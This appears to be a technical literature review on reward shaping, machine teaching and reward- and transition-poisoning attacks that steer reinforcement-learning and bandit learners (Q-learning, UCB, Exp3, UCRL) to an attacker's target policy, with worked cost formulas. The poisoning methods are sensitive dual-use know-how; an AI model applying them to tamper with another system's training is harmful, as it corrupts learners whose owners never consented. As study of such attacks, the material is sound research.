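Wiewiora (2011) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a large family of learners, potential-based bonuses have the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. Consider two Q-learning agents with the same learning rate. One receives the bonuses. The other receives none, but each entry in its Q-table starts higher by Φ(s), the potential of that entry's state. If both have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

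In the example of two states with potentials 0 and 5, suppose the shaped learner starts with estimates of zero and the other learner starts with estimates equal to the potentials. Both take the step forward, which has no reward of its own. The shaped learner receives 4.5 and expects nothing further, so its estimate was too low by 4.5. The other learner receives nothing but reaches a state it values at 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so its starting estimate of zero was also too low by 4.5. Both learners correct their estimates by the same fraction of 4.5. Wiewiora's proof makes this comparison for an arbitrary step and extends it to the whole sequence by induction.

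The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the learners behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values. Such learners include those that always take the top-ranked action, those that sometimes explore at random, and those that use the softmax rule, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability. The result also extends to Sarsa and related methods.

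*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. The requirement of identical experiences is milder than it looks, because two learners that choose actions with the same probabilities and make the same updates will generate any given sequence of experiences with the same probability. The requirement that the learner keep a table matters more. Wiewiora suggests setting the table's starting values directly when possible, instead of shaping the rewards, but leaves open whether shaping has further benefits when the states are continuous.

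A teacher outside the algorithm cannot edit the learner's table of value estimates. Potential-based shaping lets it do almost the same thing once, at the start of learning, by raising or lowering all the estimates in a state together. But the effect depends on the estimates the learner already had, which the teacher may not be able to see.

Suppose the only reward is 10 for reaching a goal, γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at zero. If the teacher sets a potential of 20 everywhere except at the goal, each ordinary step adds a bonus of 0.9 · 20 − 20 = −2. The estimate for any action the learner tries then falls below the estimates for untried actions, so it keeps trying new ones. With a potential of −20, the bonus is 2, and the learner tends to repeat whatever it did first. Both bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, but the second could greatly delay its discovery. Wiewiora notes that Q-learning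 may need exponential time to find a goal when its estimates start too low, while optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments. A saboteur limited to potential-based bonuses could not make a bad policy optimal, but might still keep the learner from finding a good one.

The equivalence does not directly apply to policy-gradient learners, which have no Q-table. The cancellation still applies to a common kind that scores each action by the rewards that follow it. In a task that never ends, or one whose potentials are zero at the end, shaping lowers the score of every action in state s by Φ(s). On average, this does not change the direction of the update, because the learner raises or lowers probabilities according to how the actions compare. However, the bonus can make individual updates more or less noisy, which may make the learner improve faster or slower.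 The same bonus therefore changes a Q-learner's starting point but a policy-gradient learner's noise, so a teacher who does not know which kind it faces cannot predict the benefit.

### How much time does shaping save?

In principle, the optimal value of each state, which is the total future reward the best policy earns from there, is an excellent potential. Consider a corridor where the last step pays 10 and γ is 0.9. The states are worth 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, counting back from the end. If the teacher uses these values as potentials, a step from the second-last state to the last earns 0.9 · 10 − 9 = 0, and a step back from the second-last state earns 0.9 · 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The learner can recognise the right move from a single step, without waiting for the reward at the goal to propagate back.

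Even this potential may help less than it should. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested it on a 25-by-25 grid and found that the benefit depended on the learner's initial Q-values. If every Q-value starts at zero, a correct move earns zero and stays tied with untried moves, so the learner keeps trying those. If the Q-values start slightly below zero, a correct move has the highest Q-value as soon as the learner tries it.

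A teacher who knew the optimal values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess. Ng and colleagues tested some guesses on a grid, in experiments that Klassen summarises. The start and the goal were in opposite corners, each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. A learner heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A state 8 squares from the goal has a potential of −10, and moving one square closer earns a bonus of 1.25. They also tried half of this potential. In a second task, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time,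 but they prove no bound on the reduction.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, do prove one, for a learner they modified to use the hint. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from experience and adds an exploration bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Their version also receives an approximate value Ṽ(s) for each state and a factor β such that the true optimal value is never more than β · Ṽ(s). It uses Ṽ to scale the exploration bonuses and caps its value estimates at β · Ṽ(s).

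The cut-off lets the learner ignore whole regions. Suppose going right at a fork is worth 8, while the state to the left has an approximate value of 3. If β is 1.5, going left can be worth at most 4.5, so the learner soon stops trying it and no longer visits any state it can reach only that way. If β is 3, the limit is 9, which is more than 8, so the hint rules out neither direction. The number of tries before the learner drops a bad action grows with β² and shrinks with the square of the gap between the best action's value and the bad action's limit. When β is 1.5, that gap is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5.

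In the resulting bound, the main part of the regret over T episodes is on the order of

H · β · Ṽ_max · √(S_remain · A · T),

ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the length of an episode, A is the number of actions, Ṽ_max is the largest approximate value, and S_remain is the number of states that the hint does not rule out. In a maze where the learner starts in the middle and the hint eliminates one half, the square root falls by about 29%. It would fall by 90% if only one state in a hundred remained. The rest of the bound grows only logarithmically with T, but it can be large when the gaps are small.

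Gupta and colleagues simulated three kinds of maze and made the hints by multiplying the true values by random factors. With β at 1.5 and 1.9, the learner that used both modifications generally had the lowest regret. The learner with only the cut-off came next, ahead of the one with only the scaled exploration bonuses and ordinary UCBVI. The hint helped most in a double corridor, where half of the states were irrelevant, and less in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way.

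This is good evidence that a rough idea of the values can greatly reduce exploration. But the gain comes from modifications inside the learner, so a teacher who cannot change the algorithm does not get the same reduction. An ordinary Q-learner has no cut-off, and when it receives the same information through a potential-based bonus, it uses that information only as a starting point.

### Rewards designed for one task

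Potential-based bonuses are also hard for people to read, since they can attach a different number to every move. This matters if the learner is a student in an educational game, or if an engineer has to check the rewards. Devidze therefore developed EXPRD, a method for designing what he calls explicable rewards. It searches for rewards that are nonzero in only a few places but still informative, and that lead the learner to an optimal policy.

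Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, preserve the best policy with a condition that a teacher can check in a known task. The teacher starts with an optimal target policy and calculates how far each other action falls short of it in each state. The new rewards must make every shortfall at least as large as it was under the original rewards. Any policy that is optimal under the new rewards is then also optimal under the original ones.

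For the child at the gate, going home is worth 1 less than going to the park. A bonus of 1 for the park increases this gap to 2, so it satisfies the condition, although it is not potential-based. The condition excludes the bonus of 0.5 for television because it would reduce the gap to 0.5, even though that bonus is harmless. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary, but it still allows simple rewards, such as one number per action for a whole region.

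Within these limits, the teacher picks the rewards that should improve the learner's current policy most. Devidze and colleagues measure this state by state, giving more weight to states that both the learner and the target policy visit often. In its simplest form, the score for a state is

sum over actions a of p(a)² · (A(a) − A_avg) · (R(a) − R_avg).

Here p(a) is the probability that the learner takes action a, A(a) is how good the action is according to the target policy, and R(a) is its new reward. A_avg and R_avg are the averages over the learner's choices. The score is high when better-than-average actions get better-than-average rewards. Because of the square, a reward for an action the learner almost never takes counts for very little. As the learner improves, the probabilities change, and the teacher designs new rewards.

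The formula contains no learning rate or update rule, so Devidze and colleagues present it as a general measure that can be used without knowing the learner's algorithm. But they derived it from one step of a simple policy-gradient learner, and a Q-learner with old estimates to correct could respond quite differently. The teacher also has to know the learner's current policy, which requires more access to the learner than potential-based shaping does.

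The earlier four-room experiment, in which adaptive rewards worked better than fixed ones, used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The goal paid 10, each episode lasted up to 30 steps, and the chosen action had a 5% chance of being replaced by another. The designed reward for each action had to be the same throughout each of 10 regions. Adaptive rewards also worked better in a second task, where the learner had to pick up a key in a corridor before going to the goal. The three sets of fixed rewards were the original rewards, rewards that met only the safety condition, and rewards from EXPRD. Results were averaged over 40 runs in the rooms and 30 in the corridor. In the rooms, adapting helped more with a group of learners that had five different bad habits, such as often taking the wrong action at doorways, than with a learner that began by acting at random.

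Those learners differed in their starting policies but all used the same algorithm. Devidze's thesis tests another method, EXPLORS, with both REINFORCE and Q-learning on a chain of states. But in EXPLORS the learner designs its own rewards, so the experiment does not show whether one teacher's rewards would suit both kinds of learner.

Devidze and colleagues also warn that rewards that keep changing could make learning unstable. The safety condition applies to each set of rewards separately, and a Q-learner would carry estimates from one set into the next. Potential-based bonuses are a safer way to adapt the rewards. Jenner and colleagues rederive an earlier result that the potentials may vary over time, and the sum still cancels as long as the teacher subtracts the same potential when the learner leaves a state as it credited when the learner arrived.

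## What can a teacher do without knowing the algorithm?

Potential-based bonuses don't change the best policy, whatever algorithm the learner uses. A teacher who wants the learner to adopt a different policy needs another method, and may not know the learner's algorithm. The teacher can watch the learner and respond to its mistakes, or rely on a guarantee that the learner performs well. The first approach is easiest to analyse when the learner is a classifier.

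### Quizzing a classifier

Dasgupta and colleagues study a learner whose rule always fits the examples it has seen, but the teacher does not know which class of rules the learner chooses from. Suppose each item has three measurements and the learner looks at only one. The six items are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and the same three with minus signs. The correct rule labels the first three positive and the others negative. A teacher who knew that the learner looks at the second measurement would show it (2, 1, 3) and (−2, −1, −3), the two items closest to the cut-off on that measurement.

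A teacher who doesn't know this and prepares the whole lesson in advance has to show all six items. If the teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3), a learner that looks at the second measurement sees positive examples only at 2 and 3, so it may put its cut-off at 1.5 and get the missing item wrong. Leaving out any other item creates the same problem for some learner. With k measurements, the teacher needs all 2k items, although two would be enough for any single learner.

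According to Dasgupta and colleagues, a teacher who never observes the learner can in general do no better than show random examples. A teacher who interacts with the learner can do much better. In each round, the learner provides its current rule as a black box, and the teacher tests it on every item to find the mistakes. The teacher must then choose which mistakes to correct, because correcting all of them might take almost as many examples as there are items.

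The method of Dasgupta and colleagues favours items that the learner keeps getting wrong. The teacher starts by giving each of the m items a weight of 1/m and a random threshold from an exponential distribution. After each test, the teacher doubles the weights of all the items the learner got wrong, and repeats this until those weights add up to at least 1. Whenever a weight passes its item's threshold for the first time, the teacher shows the learner that item with its correct label. The lesson ends when the learner makes no mistakes.

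Let t be the size of the smallest teaching set, N an upper bound on the number of rules the learner might hold, and δ the probability of failure that the teacher accepts. The expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t · log₂(2m)) · ln(N/δ).

The proof compares the lesson with the smallest teaching set, which the teacher never sees. Every wrong rule mislabels at least one of the t items in that set, so each doubling includes the weight of at least one of them. A weight starts at 1/m and never exceeds 2, because the teacher doubles weights only while the mistakes add up to less than 1. The weight of each of the t items can therefore double at most log₂(2m) times, so the whole lesson has at most t · log₂(2m) doublings. Each doubling adds less than 1 to the total weight of all items, which started at 1. The thresholds are set so that the expected number of examples is at most ln(N/δ) times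 the final total. They are also low enough that, once the mistakes of a wrong rule weigh 1, the teacher has almost certainly shown one of them and eliminated the rule.

In the earlier cut-off problem, a teacher who knew the learner's class needed two examples. With a million items and a 10% chance of failure, the bound for a teacher who does not know the class but can interact with the learner is about 690. Without interaction, that teacher might have to label all million items.

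The teacher also has to ask many questions. The learner might be considering just one wrong rule, which differs from the correct one on a single item, and the teacher can exclude that possibility only by testing or showing every item. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that this makes the method better suited to machines than to people. In one experiment, it chose 19 teaching examples from 4,000 points in a moon-shaped pattern and delivered them in five batches. In another, it chose 4,445 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Teaching stopped when the learner's accuracy was within 0.01 of what it reached with all the data.

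### Estimating how the learner changes

That method relies on a learner that never contradicts an earlier example. Many learners forget, or adjust only partly to each new lesson. *Iterative Machine Teaching for Black-box Markov Learners* (Wang, Zilles and colleagues, 2023) models such a learner as an MDP in which the states are what the learner currently knows and the actions are the teacher's lessons. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the lesson. The teacher sees the state, perhaps by giving a quiz, but does not know these probabilities.

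To simplify the problem, Wang and colleagues assume that each probability is a weighted sum of d known features, so the teacher only has to estimate the weights. It starts with a rough guess, for example from earlier students. In their simulation, one feature is high for states close to where a step of gradient descent would take the learner. The other makes the learner's moves more random when the lesson is difficult.

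As the lessons proceed, the teacher compares the learner's moves with its predictions and updates its estimate by least squares. It also keeps a set of weights that remain plausible, and plans the course of lessons that would take the least effort under the most favourable weights in that set. If a lesson works less well than those weights implied, the teacher rules out some of the optimistic weights. The teacher thus explores in much the same way as a UCB learner.

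Wang and colleagues compare their teacher's cost with C*, an upper bound on the expected cost of an optimal teacher who knows the weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their teacher's cost grows at most with the square of C*. It grows only in proportion to C* under what they call epiphany learning, where the learner has at least a fixed chance at every step of suddenly grasping the whole target. In simulations with 100 knowledge states and 20 possible lessons, their teacher needed fewer lessons than one who chose at random but more than the optimal teacher.

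The result depends on having the right features. Suppose that in some state one lesson works once in a thousand attempts and another never works. A model that confuses the two is wrong by only 0.001, but a teacher who plans with it repeats the useless lesson forever. Wang and colleagues give a three-state example in which a similarly small error makes the teaching cost infinite. An epiphany learner would eventually escape by itself, so they can still bound the teaching cost for this learner when the model is slightly wrong.

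"Black-box" here means that the teacher knows the form of a model of the learner but not all of its parameters. The teacher must also see what the learner currently knows. For a Q-learner, that would be the Q-table, so a teacher who sees only actions needs a different approach.

### Making the target policy clearly the best

A teacher who controls the rewards doesn't need to know how the learner finds the best policy. If the teacher changes the rewards so that the target policy is the best by a clear margin, any learner that is good at finding the best policy will adopt the target.

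Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. The target action gives a reward of 0.4 and the other action gives 0.9. The teacher wants the target's reward to be higher by at least 0.1, so the teacher has to lower the other action's reward by at least 0.6, to 0.3 or less.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) work out the corresponding reduction for an MDP in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. They score a policy by its average reward per step and require the target policy to score at least ε more than every other policy. With 10 states and four actions, there are 1,048,575 other policies, but the teacher has to check only the target's 30 neighbours, which differ from it in the action taken in a single state. This is enough because any other policy can be improved by changing its action in one state at a time until it becomes the target. The last policy before the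 target is a neighbour, and if it scores at least ε less than the target, so does the policy at the start.

Consider the neighbour that takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target. Let V(s) be the value of following the target from s, and Q(s, a) the Q-value of taking a first and following the target afterwards. Every time the neighbour visits s, it gives up V(s) − Q(s, a). If it spends a share μ of its steps there, the difference in scores is

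score of target − score of neighbour = μ · (V(s) − Q(s, a)).

Lowering the reward for a in s by Δ lowers Q(s, a) by the same amount. It leaves V(s) unchanged, because the target policy never takes a in that state. The margin condition is therefore μ · (V(s) − Q(s, a) + Δ) ≥ ε, and the smallest reduction that satisfies it is

Δ = Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ,

or zero if this is negative. In the two-action case there is only one state, so μ is 1 and the formula gives 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the values differed by the same 0.5 but the neighbour spent only a fifth of its steps in the state, the last term would be 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and the reduction would be 1. A rarely visited state contributes little to the score, so the teacher has to lower the reward there by more to create the same margin.

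For a learner that discounts later rewards, the margin has to be in the same units as the score. Rakhsha and Radanovic use a score equal to the discounted total times 1 − γ, which is again an average per step, and the formula is correct for that score. In their 2021 paper on unknown environments, Rakhsha and colleagues define the score as the discounted total but use the average in the proofs. If the score is the total, the last term of the formula should be (1 − γ) · ε/μ.

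In the two-action case with γ = 0.9, always choosing the target is worth 4 in total and always choosing the rival is worth 9. The teacher can bring the rival's total down to 3.9 by lowering its reward by 0.51, to 0.39. The uncorrected formula lowers the reward by 0.6, which brings the total down to 3 and creates a margin of 1 instead of 0.1. The attack still works, but it changes the rewards more than necessary.

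### Paying only for mistakes

Like the parent who penalised only the park and the television, this teacher leaves target actions alone and pays only for off-target steps. This gives the bound

average reward change per step ≤ largest Δ × share of off-target steps.

If the teacher also counts a penalty of λ for each off-target step, as in the earlier cost formula, λ is added to the largest Δ.

In the two-action case, each choice of the rival adds 0.1 to the learner's regret, measured in the altered rewards. A learner with a regret of 10 after 10,000 steps has therefore chosen the rival at most 100 times. The teacher has changed the rewards by at most 60 in total, or an average of 0.006 per step.

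A larger margin can reduce the total change the attack requires. With a margin of 0.5, the teacher has to lower the rival by 1, but a regret of 10 now allows only 20 off-target steps, so the total change is at most 20. This assumes that the learner's regret stays the same. It might not, because regret guarantees usually get weaker as the range of rewards grows. A reduction of 1 may also be easier to notice than one of 0.6.

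The teacher could instead raise the reward for the target action by 0.3 and lower the rival's by 0.3. This halves the largest change and works well for a learner that receives a table of rewards once and plans from it. With a learner that acts over time, the teacher would have to change a reward by 0.3 at every step, even when the learner takes the target action. Rakhsha and colleagues compared the two approaches in a chain of four states, using a learner called UCRL, which has a no-regret guarantee. The total change to the rewards grew in proportion to time when the teacher could alter the rewards for target actions, and more slowly than time when it left them unchanged.

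### Changing where actions lead

A teacher can also make a rival action worse by changing which states it leads to. Rakhsha and colleagues shift some of the action's transition probability to the state with the lowest value under the target policy. They leave the transitions of target actions alone, for the same reason as with rewards, and keep a small share of every original probability so the learner can still reach every state.

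Reward changes of unlimited size can always create the margin, but transition changes sometimes can't. If every state and action gives the same reward, it makes no difference where an action leads. In the four-state chain, transition changes couldn't create a margin above 0.85.

Rakhsha and Radanovic combine the two methods. Their simulations give the teacher a penalty of 3 for each unit of reward change and 1 for each unit of probability change. If the teacher has to lower a rival's Q-value by 0.5, doing so through the reward incurs a penalty of 1.5. If the rival sometimes leads to a state worth 5 more than the worst state, the teacher can get the same reduction, ignoring discounting, by moving a probability of 0.1 from the better state to the worst one. One probability falls by 0.1 and the other rises by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.2. The construction behind their upper bound changes transitions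 first, as long as that incurs the smaller penalty, and uses rewards for the rest.

Leaving target actions alone also makes the best attack easier to compute, because the problem splits into small, separate problems, one for each state and non-target action. For a chain of 100 states, Rakhsha and Radanovic found the best combined attack under this restriction in about 1.3 seconds. Without it, an approximate solution took 273 seconds.

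### When the teacher does not know the environment either

So far, the teacher has known the reward for every action and where the action leads. U2, a method by Rakhsha and colleagues, doesn't require this knowledge. L learners take turns in the same environment, each for T steps. The teacher uses the first learners to explore the environment, then teaches the target policy to the rest.

During exploration, the teacher replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. All policies are then equally good. But a learner with a performance guarantee must also succeed in environments where a certain action is slightly better or slightly worse than the rest, and it can't distinguish between all these environments without trying that action.

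For each action a and state s, the proof assumes that the learner almost always finds a policy whose average reward is within α of the best, and that any policy that takes a in s spends at least a share g of its steps in s. It then compares the fair coin with two slightly biased ones, used only for that action in that state. A heads probability of 1/2 + α/g is high enough that every policy within α of the best takes a in s, and 1/2 − α/g is low enough that none does. If the learner rarely tried a in s, its experience would be almost the same with all three coins, and it would make the same choice. It would then be wrong too often with one of the biased coins, which would violate its guarantee.

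If α is 0.01 and g is 0.2, the biased coins land heads 55% and 45% of the time. Telling either from a fair coin takes on the order of 400 flips. The minimum number of tries that Rakhsha and colleagues prove is proportional to this number but has small constants. With four combinations of state and action, a learner that misses its guarantee once in 10,000 times will, with probability 7/8, try each action at least 22 times. A learner with a more precise guarantee has to explore more, which gives the teacher more data.

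The teacher sees the true rewards before replacing them. It records them, along with where each action leads, and builds a confidence set of all the environments that are still plausible. The ranges of plausible rewards and transition probabilities for an action shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been tried.

For the remaining learners, the teacher chooses a reduction that works in every plausible environment. It uses the earlier formula with the highest plausible Q-value for the rival, the lowest plausible value for the target policy, and the lowest plausible share of visits:

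Δ = Q_high(s, a) − V_low(s) + ε/μ_low.

Suppose the two-action choice ends the episode, and the teacher knows only that the target's reward is between 0.35 and 0.45 and the rival's is between 0.85 and 0.95. The teacher lowers the rival's reward by 0.95 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.7, which is 0.1 more than a fully informed teacher would need. Exploration continues until a test on the data guarantees that this excess is at most m for every action, where the teacher chooses m in advance.

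The main theorem bounds the average cost by the sum of two terms:

(k₀/L) · C + (largest Δ* + m + λ) · (share of off-target steps).

Here k₀ is an upper bound on the number of learners used for exploration, and C bounds the cost of a single exploration step. Δ* is the reduction that a fully informed teacher would use, and the share of off-target steps is the largest that the learner's guarantee allows. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4p, where the teacher also chooses p. The first term vanishes as the sequence of learners gets longer, because k₀ grows only logarithmically with L, and the second vanishes as each learner takes more steps.

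### How demanding the conditions are

The sequence of learners has to be very long for exploration to take only a small share of it. Suppose an environment has two states and two actions, with rewards that span a range of 1 and have noise with a standard deviation of about 1. With γ = 0.9, m = 0.1, p = 0.05 and a million learners, U2 stops exploring only after the learners have tried each action in each state more than two billion times. If each learner takes 100,000 steps, spread evenly across the states and actions, exploration takes at least 90,000 of the million learners. With 100 million learners, it would take about 112,000, a little over 0.1%.

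The test needs so much data because it allows for errors that build up over many steps and compares the rival's best case with the target's worst case. A less cautious test might stop much sooner. Accepting m = 1 would alone cut the data needed by a factor of about 100. Even so, the theorem shows what is possible with an enormous supply of learners and doesn't provide a practical method for teaching a few.

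It also doesn't help a teacher with a single learner and no data, because that learner would spend all its training on coin flips. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that a teacher can skip exploration if it has already watched other learners in the same environment. It can then use the robust reduction on a single learner. The reduction will be larger if the data are sparse, and the teacher still needs observations of every action in every state.

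Each learner needs a fairly strong guarantee. In T steps, it must find a policy with α below about 0.35 times the share of visits to the least visited state, with a failure probability below 1/(8SA), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. In the four-state chain with two actions, one move in ten leads to a random state, so every state gets at least 2.5% of the visits under any policy. If the least visited state gets only 2.5%, the learner must come within 0.009 of the best average reward and fail less than once in 64 times. It must also take only a sublinear number of off-target steps, which a Q-learner that keeps exploring at a constant rate does not do. When Rakhsha and Radanovic used their method for a known environment to teach a Q-learner that explored at a rate of 0.001, the average cost stopped falling after a while.

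Finally, every policy has to visit every state. The random moves in the chain ensure this, but many ordinary tasks do not meet the condition. A child who always goes to the park after school never gets home, so the theorem does not cover that example. The parent's penalties would still work, because the parent already knows the reward for each action, but it is hard to guarantee that the coin flips will produce enough data about a place that some policies never reach.

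Although U2 treats the environment as unknown, it still needs the lists of states and actions, the discount factor, the probabilities of the starting states and a bound on the noise in the rewards. It also has to observe every state, action and true reward, and be able to replace every reward. The seller who posts fake reviews would rarely have that much access to a shopping platform.

The teacher does not need a model of the learner's internal workings. The teacher relies on the learner's guarantee instead of the learning rate, Q-table and exploration rule that a white-box teacher would use. This works because the teacher keeps the altered reward rule fixed for each learner, so the learner faces an ordinary environment of the kind its guarantee covers. A teacher who can see the Q-table can instead choose each reward to suit the learner's current estimates. Rakhsha and colleagues note that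 such adaptive attacks can be exponentially faster than fixed ones.

The teacher also doesn't know how long teaching will take. It can run U2 without knowing α or the failure probability, because it can count the learners' visits to each state itself, but it cannot predict how many off-target steps will follow. A learner that ignored its rewards for the first 10,000 steps and then learned quickly would still take only a sublinear number of off-target steps, and during those first 10,000 steps the teacher could not distinguish it from a learner that never learns.

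Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) try to relax some of these requirements in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*. In their setting, the learner can use a range of algorithms and the attacker does not know the transition probabilities. The attacker uses samples to estimate which changes to the environment would bring the learner closer to the target policy, and improves those changes by stochastic gradient descent. They tested the method in a maze.

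## How does the cost depend on the type of learner?

If the teacher changes the reward only when the learner chooses a non-target action, the total change depends on how often the learner does so. In the two-action case from the last section, the target action gives a reward of 0.4, and the teacher lowers the other action's reward by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, whenever the learner chooses it. The table shows the total change for three learners.

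| Off-target steps in T steps | Total change, T = 10,000 | Total change, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of T | 300 | 30,000 |
| √T | 60 | 600 |
| 10 ln T | about 55 | about 83 |

The 5% learner tries the rival on one step in 20 however long the lesson lasts, so the teacher's average cost stays at 0.03 per step. If the learner instead explored on 5% of steps by picking either action at random, half of those picks would be the target and the cost would halve. For the other two learners, the average cost per step falls towards zero. Their total costs are about the same over 10,000 steps, but over a million steps the √T learner's is seven times as large as the other's.

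A learner that is good at finding the best action therefore takes little interference to redirect. Rakhsha and colleagues observe that this efficiency works against the learner when someone alters its rewards.

### Random and optimistic exploration

The two-action case is a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between a few actions without moving between states. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how a teacher can teach two common bandit learners a target action without knowing the average rewards in advance.

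A teacher who doesn't know the averages could lower the rival's reward by a fixed guess, but the guess may be too small or too large. If it is 0.4, the rival still gives 0.5 on average, more than the target's 0.4. The learner keeps choosing the rival, and the teacher incurs a cost of 0.4 on nearly every step without changing the learner's choice. If the guess is 5, the learner does learn to choose the target, but each off-target step costs about eight times as much as necessary.

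Jun and colleagues have the teacher track the averages instead. One of their learners, called ε-greedy, usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far and sometimes explores by picking any action at random. Whenever the learner tries the rival, the teacher lowers the reward just enough to keep the rival's average below the target's by a safety margin, which covers errors in the teacher's estimates. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner has tried the target 1,000 times, and the teacher accepts a 5% chance of error, the margin is about 0.04.

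This learner then chooses the rival only when it explores, so the cost depends on its exploration schedule. Commonly, the chance of exploring at step t is cK/t, where K is the number of actions and c is a constant. With two actions and c = 10, the chance is 20/t after the first 20 steps. Half of the explorations choose the rival, so the number of off-target steps grows like 10 ln T. Jun and colleagues prove that the total change under this schedule is on the order of log T times the gaps between the other actions' average rewards and the target's, plus a smaller term for noise.

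Their other learner, UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), does not explore at random. It picks the action with the highest score, where

score = average reward + 3σ · √(ln t / n).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of times the learner has tried the action. If the learner stops trying an action, that action's bonus slowly grows until the learner tries it again.

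Suppose σ is 0.1 and the teacher keeps the rival's average 0.1 below the target's. The learner returns to the rival until the bonus falls below 0.1, which takes about 124 tries in a million steps and costs about 75 in total, at 0.6 per try. With a gap of 1.1 instead, each try costs 1.6, but the learner makes only about three, for a total of about 5. These figures leave out the safety margin. With the best choice of gap, the total cost grows only with the square root of log T, but in the analysis by Jun and colleagues the teacher has to know T in advance to choose that gap.

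*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) removes this requirement. The teacher widens the gap by 10% each time the learner tries the rival, so the learner tries it at most 12 times in 10,000 steps and 14 times in a million.

Zuo also proves that no teacher can do much better. The cost of redirection is at least on the order of √log T for UCB and log T for an ε-greedy learner with the decaying schedule. Whatever the teacher does, the ε-greedy learner tries the rival about log T times, and without intervention each try would pull the rival's average back towards 0.9. UCB makes no random choices, so a few large penalties can keep it away from the rival for a very long time. Random exploration makes the learner harder to teach here, just as it made a learner slower to teach in the Q-learning results.

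The lowest-cost way to teach UCB requires rewards of unlimited size. Putting the rival's average 1.1 below the target's would make it −0.7, which is impossible if rewards have to stay between 0 and 1. The teacher could then lower the rival's reward only to 0, leaving a gap of 0.4. The learner would try the rival about 10 times in a million steps, at a total cost of about 9. That cost is still low, but it again grows with log T because the gap can no longer widen.

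### When the teacher does not know which bandit learner it faces

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives a method that does not depend on the learner's algorithm. As in U2, the teacher lowers the rival's reward by the largest gap its estimates allow, but here it keeps updating those estimates throughout the lesson and adds no fixed margin. The rival therefore ends up below the target only because of the allowance for error in the estimates.

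Liu and Shroff prove that the total cost is on the order of log T with high probability if the learner's regret is also on the order of log T with high probability. This condition is stronger than it looks, because regret guarantees usually assume fixed average rewards and weaken as the margin shrinks. Here, the altered rewards drift and the margin shrinks towards zero as the estimates improve. With a margin of 0.04, a regret of 10 allows 250 off-target steps, and with a margin of 0.01 it allows 1,000. A cautious teacher could add a fixed margin of 0.1, which would increase the cost of each off-target step by 0.1.

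Knowing the learner's algorithm can still reduce the cost a lot. Liu and Shroff compared their method, which doesn't need this knowledge, with Jun and colleagues' two methods, each designed for a specific algorithm. In simulations with two actions and 100,000 steps, Liu and Shroff's method cost slightly more on an ε-greedy learner and much more on UCB, where the specialised method can exploit the formula for the exploration bonus.

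Some learners collect data for a while before they update, like the news site Liu and Shroff describe, which records clicks during the day and revises its recommendations at night. The teacher can wait for all the day's data and then calculate the smallest change to the rewards that gives the target action the highest score. This always worked in 1,000 simulated trials with five actions and 1,000 recorded rewards. The Euclidean norm of the change was less than 10% of that of the rewards for an ε-greedy learner and less than 2% for UCB. The change is smaller for UCB because its bonuses keep the scores of all the actions close together.

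### Learners that expect the rewards to change

The bandit learners discussed so far assume that each action has a fixed average reward. Others guarantee low regret without this assumption, for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. The best known of these, Exp3, chooses actions at random and gradually shifts its probabilities towards those that have done well. Its guarantee holds even if an opponent has chosen the rewards, so it might seem harder to fool.

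*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that this regret guarantee is enough for the teacher. The teacher decides in advance how it will alter the rewards, so the guarantee still applies and the learner must have low regret on the altered rewards. The teacher needs to know only how fast the regret grows, T^α, where α is 1/2 for Exp3.

If the target's reward is always at least ρ, the teacher sets the reward of every other action to 0 and leaves the target's reward unchanged. The total change to the rewards is at most a constant times T^α/ρ. In the two-action case, each time the learner chooses the rival, the teacher changes the reward by 0.9 and the learner's regret grows by 0.4. If the regret is 100 after 10,000 steps, the learner has chosen the rival at most 250 times, and the total change is at most 225.

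When the target action sometimes gives a reward of 0, the teacher has to raise its reward as well as lower the others, so it makes changes even on steps where the learner picks the target. Ma and Zhou limit these changes by letting the margin between the target's reward and the others shrink over time. For Exp3, the best rate is t^(−1/4), so the target gives at least 0.1 at step 10,000 and about 0.03 at step 1,000,000. If the margin shrank faster, the teacher would make smaller changes on target steps, but the learner would pick other actions more often. At the best rate, the total change is on the order of T^(3/4), compared with √T when the target always gives at least ρ.

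In simulations with two actions and a million steps, the teacher got Exp3 to choose the target on 98.5% of steps with a total change of about 14,500 when the target always gave 0.5 and the rival 1. When the target always gave 0, Exp3 chose it on 92.4% of steps and the total change was about 114,000.

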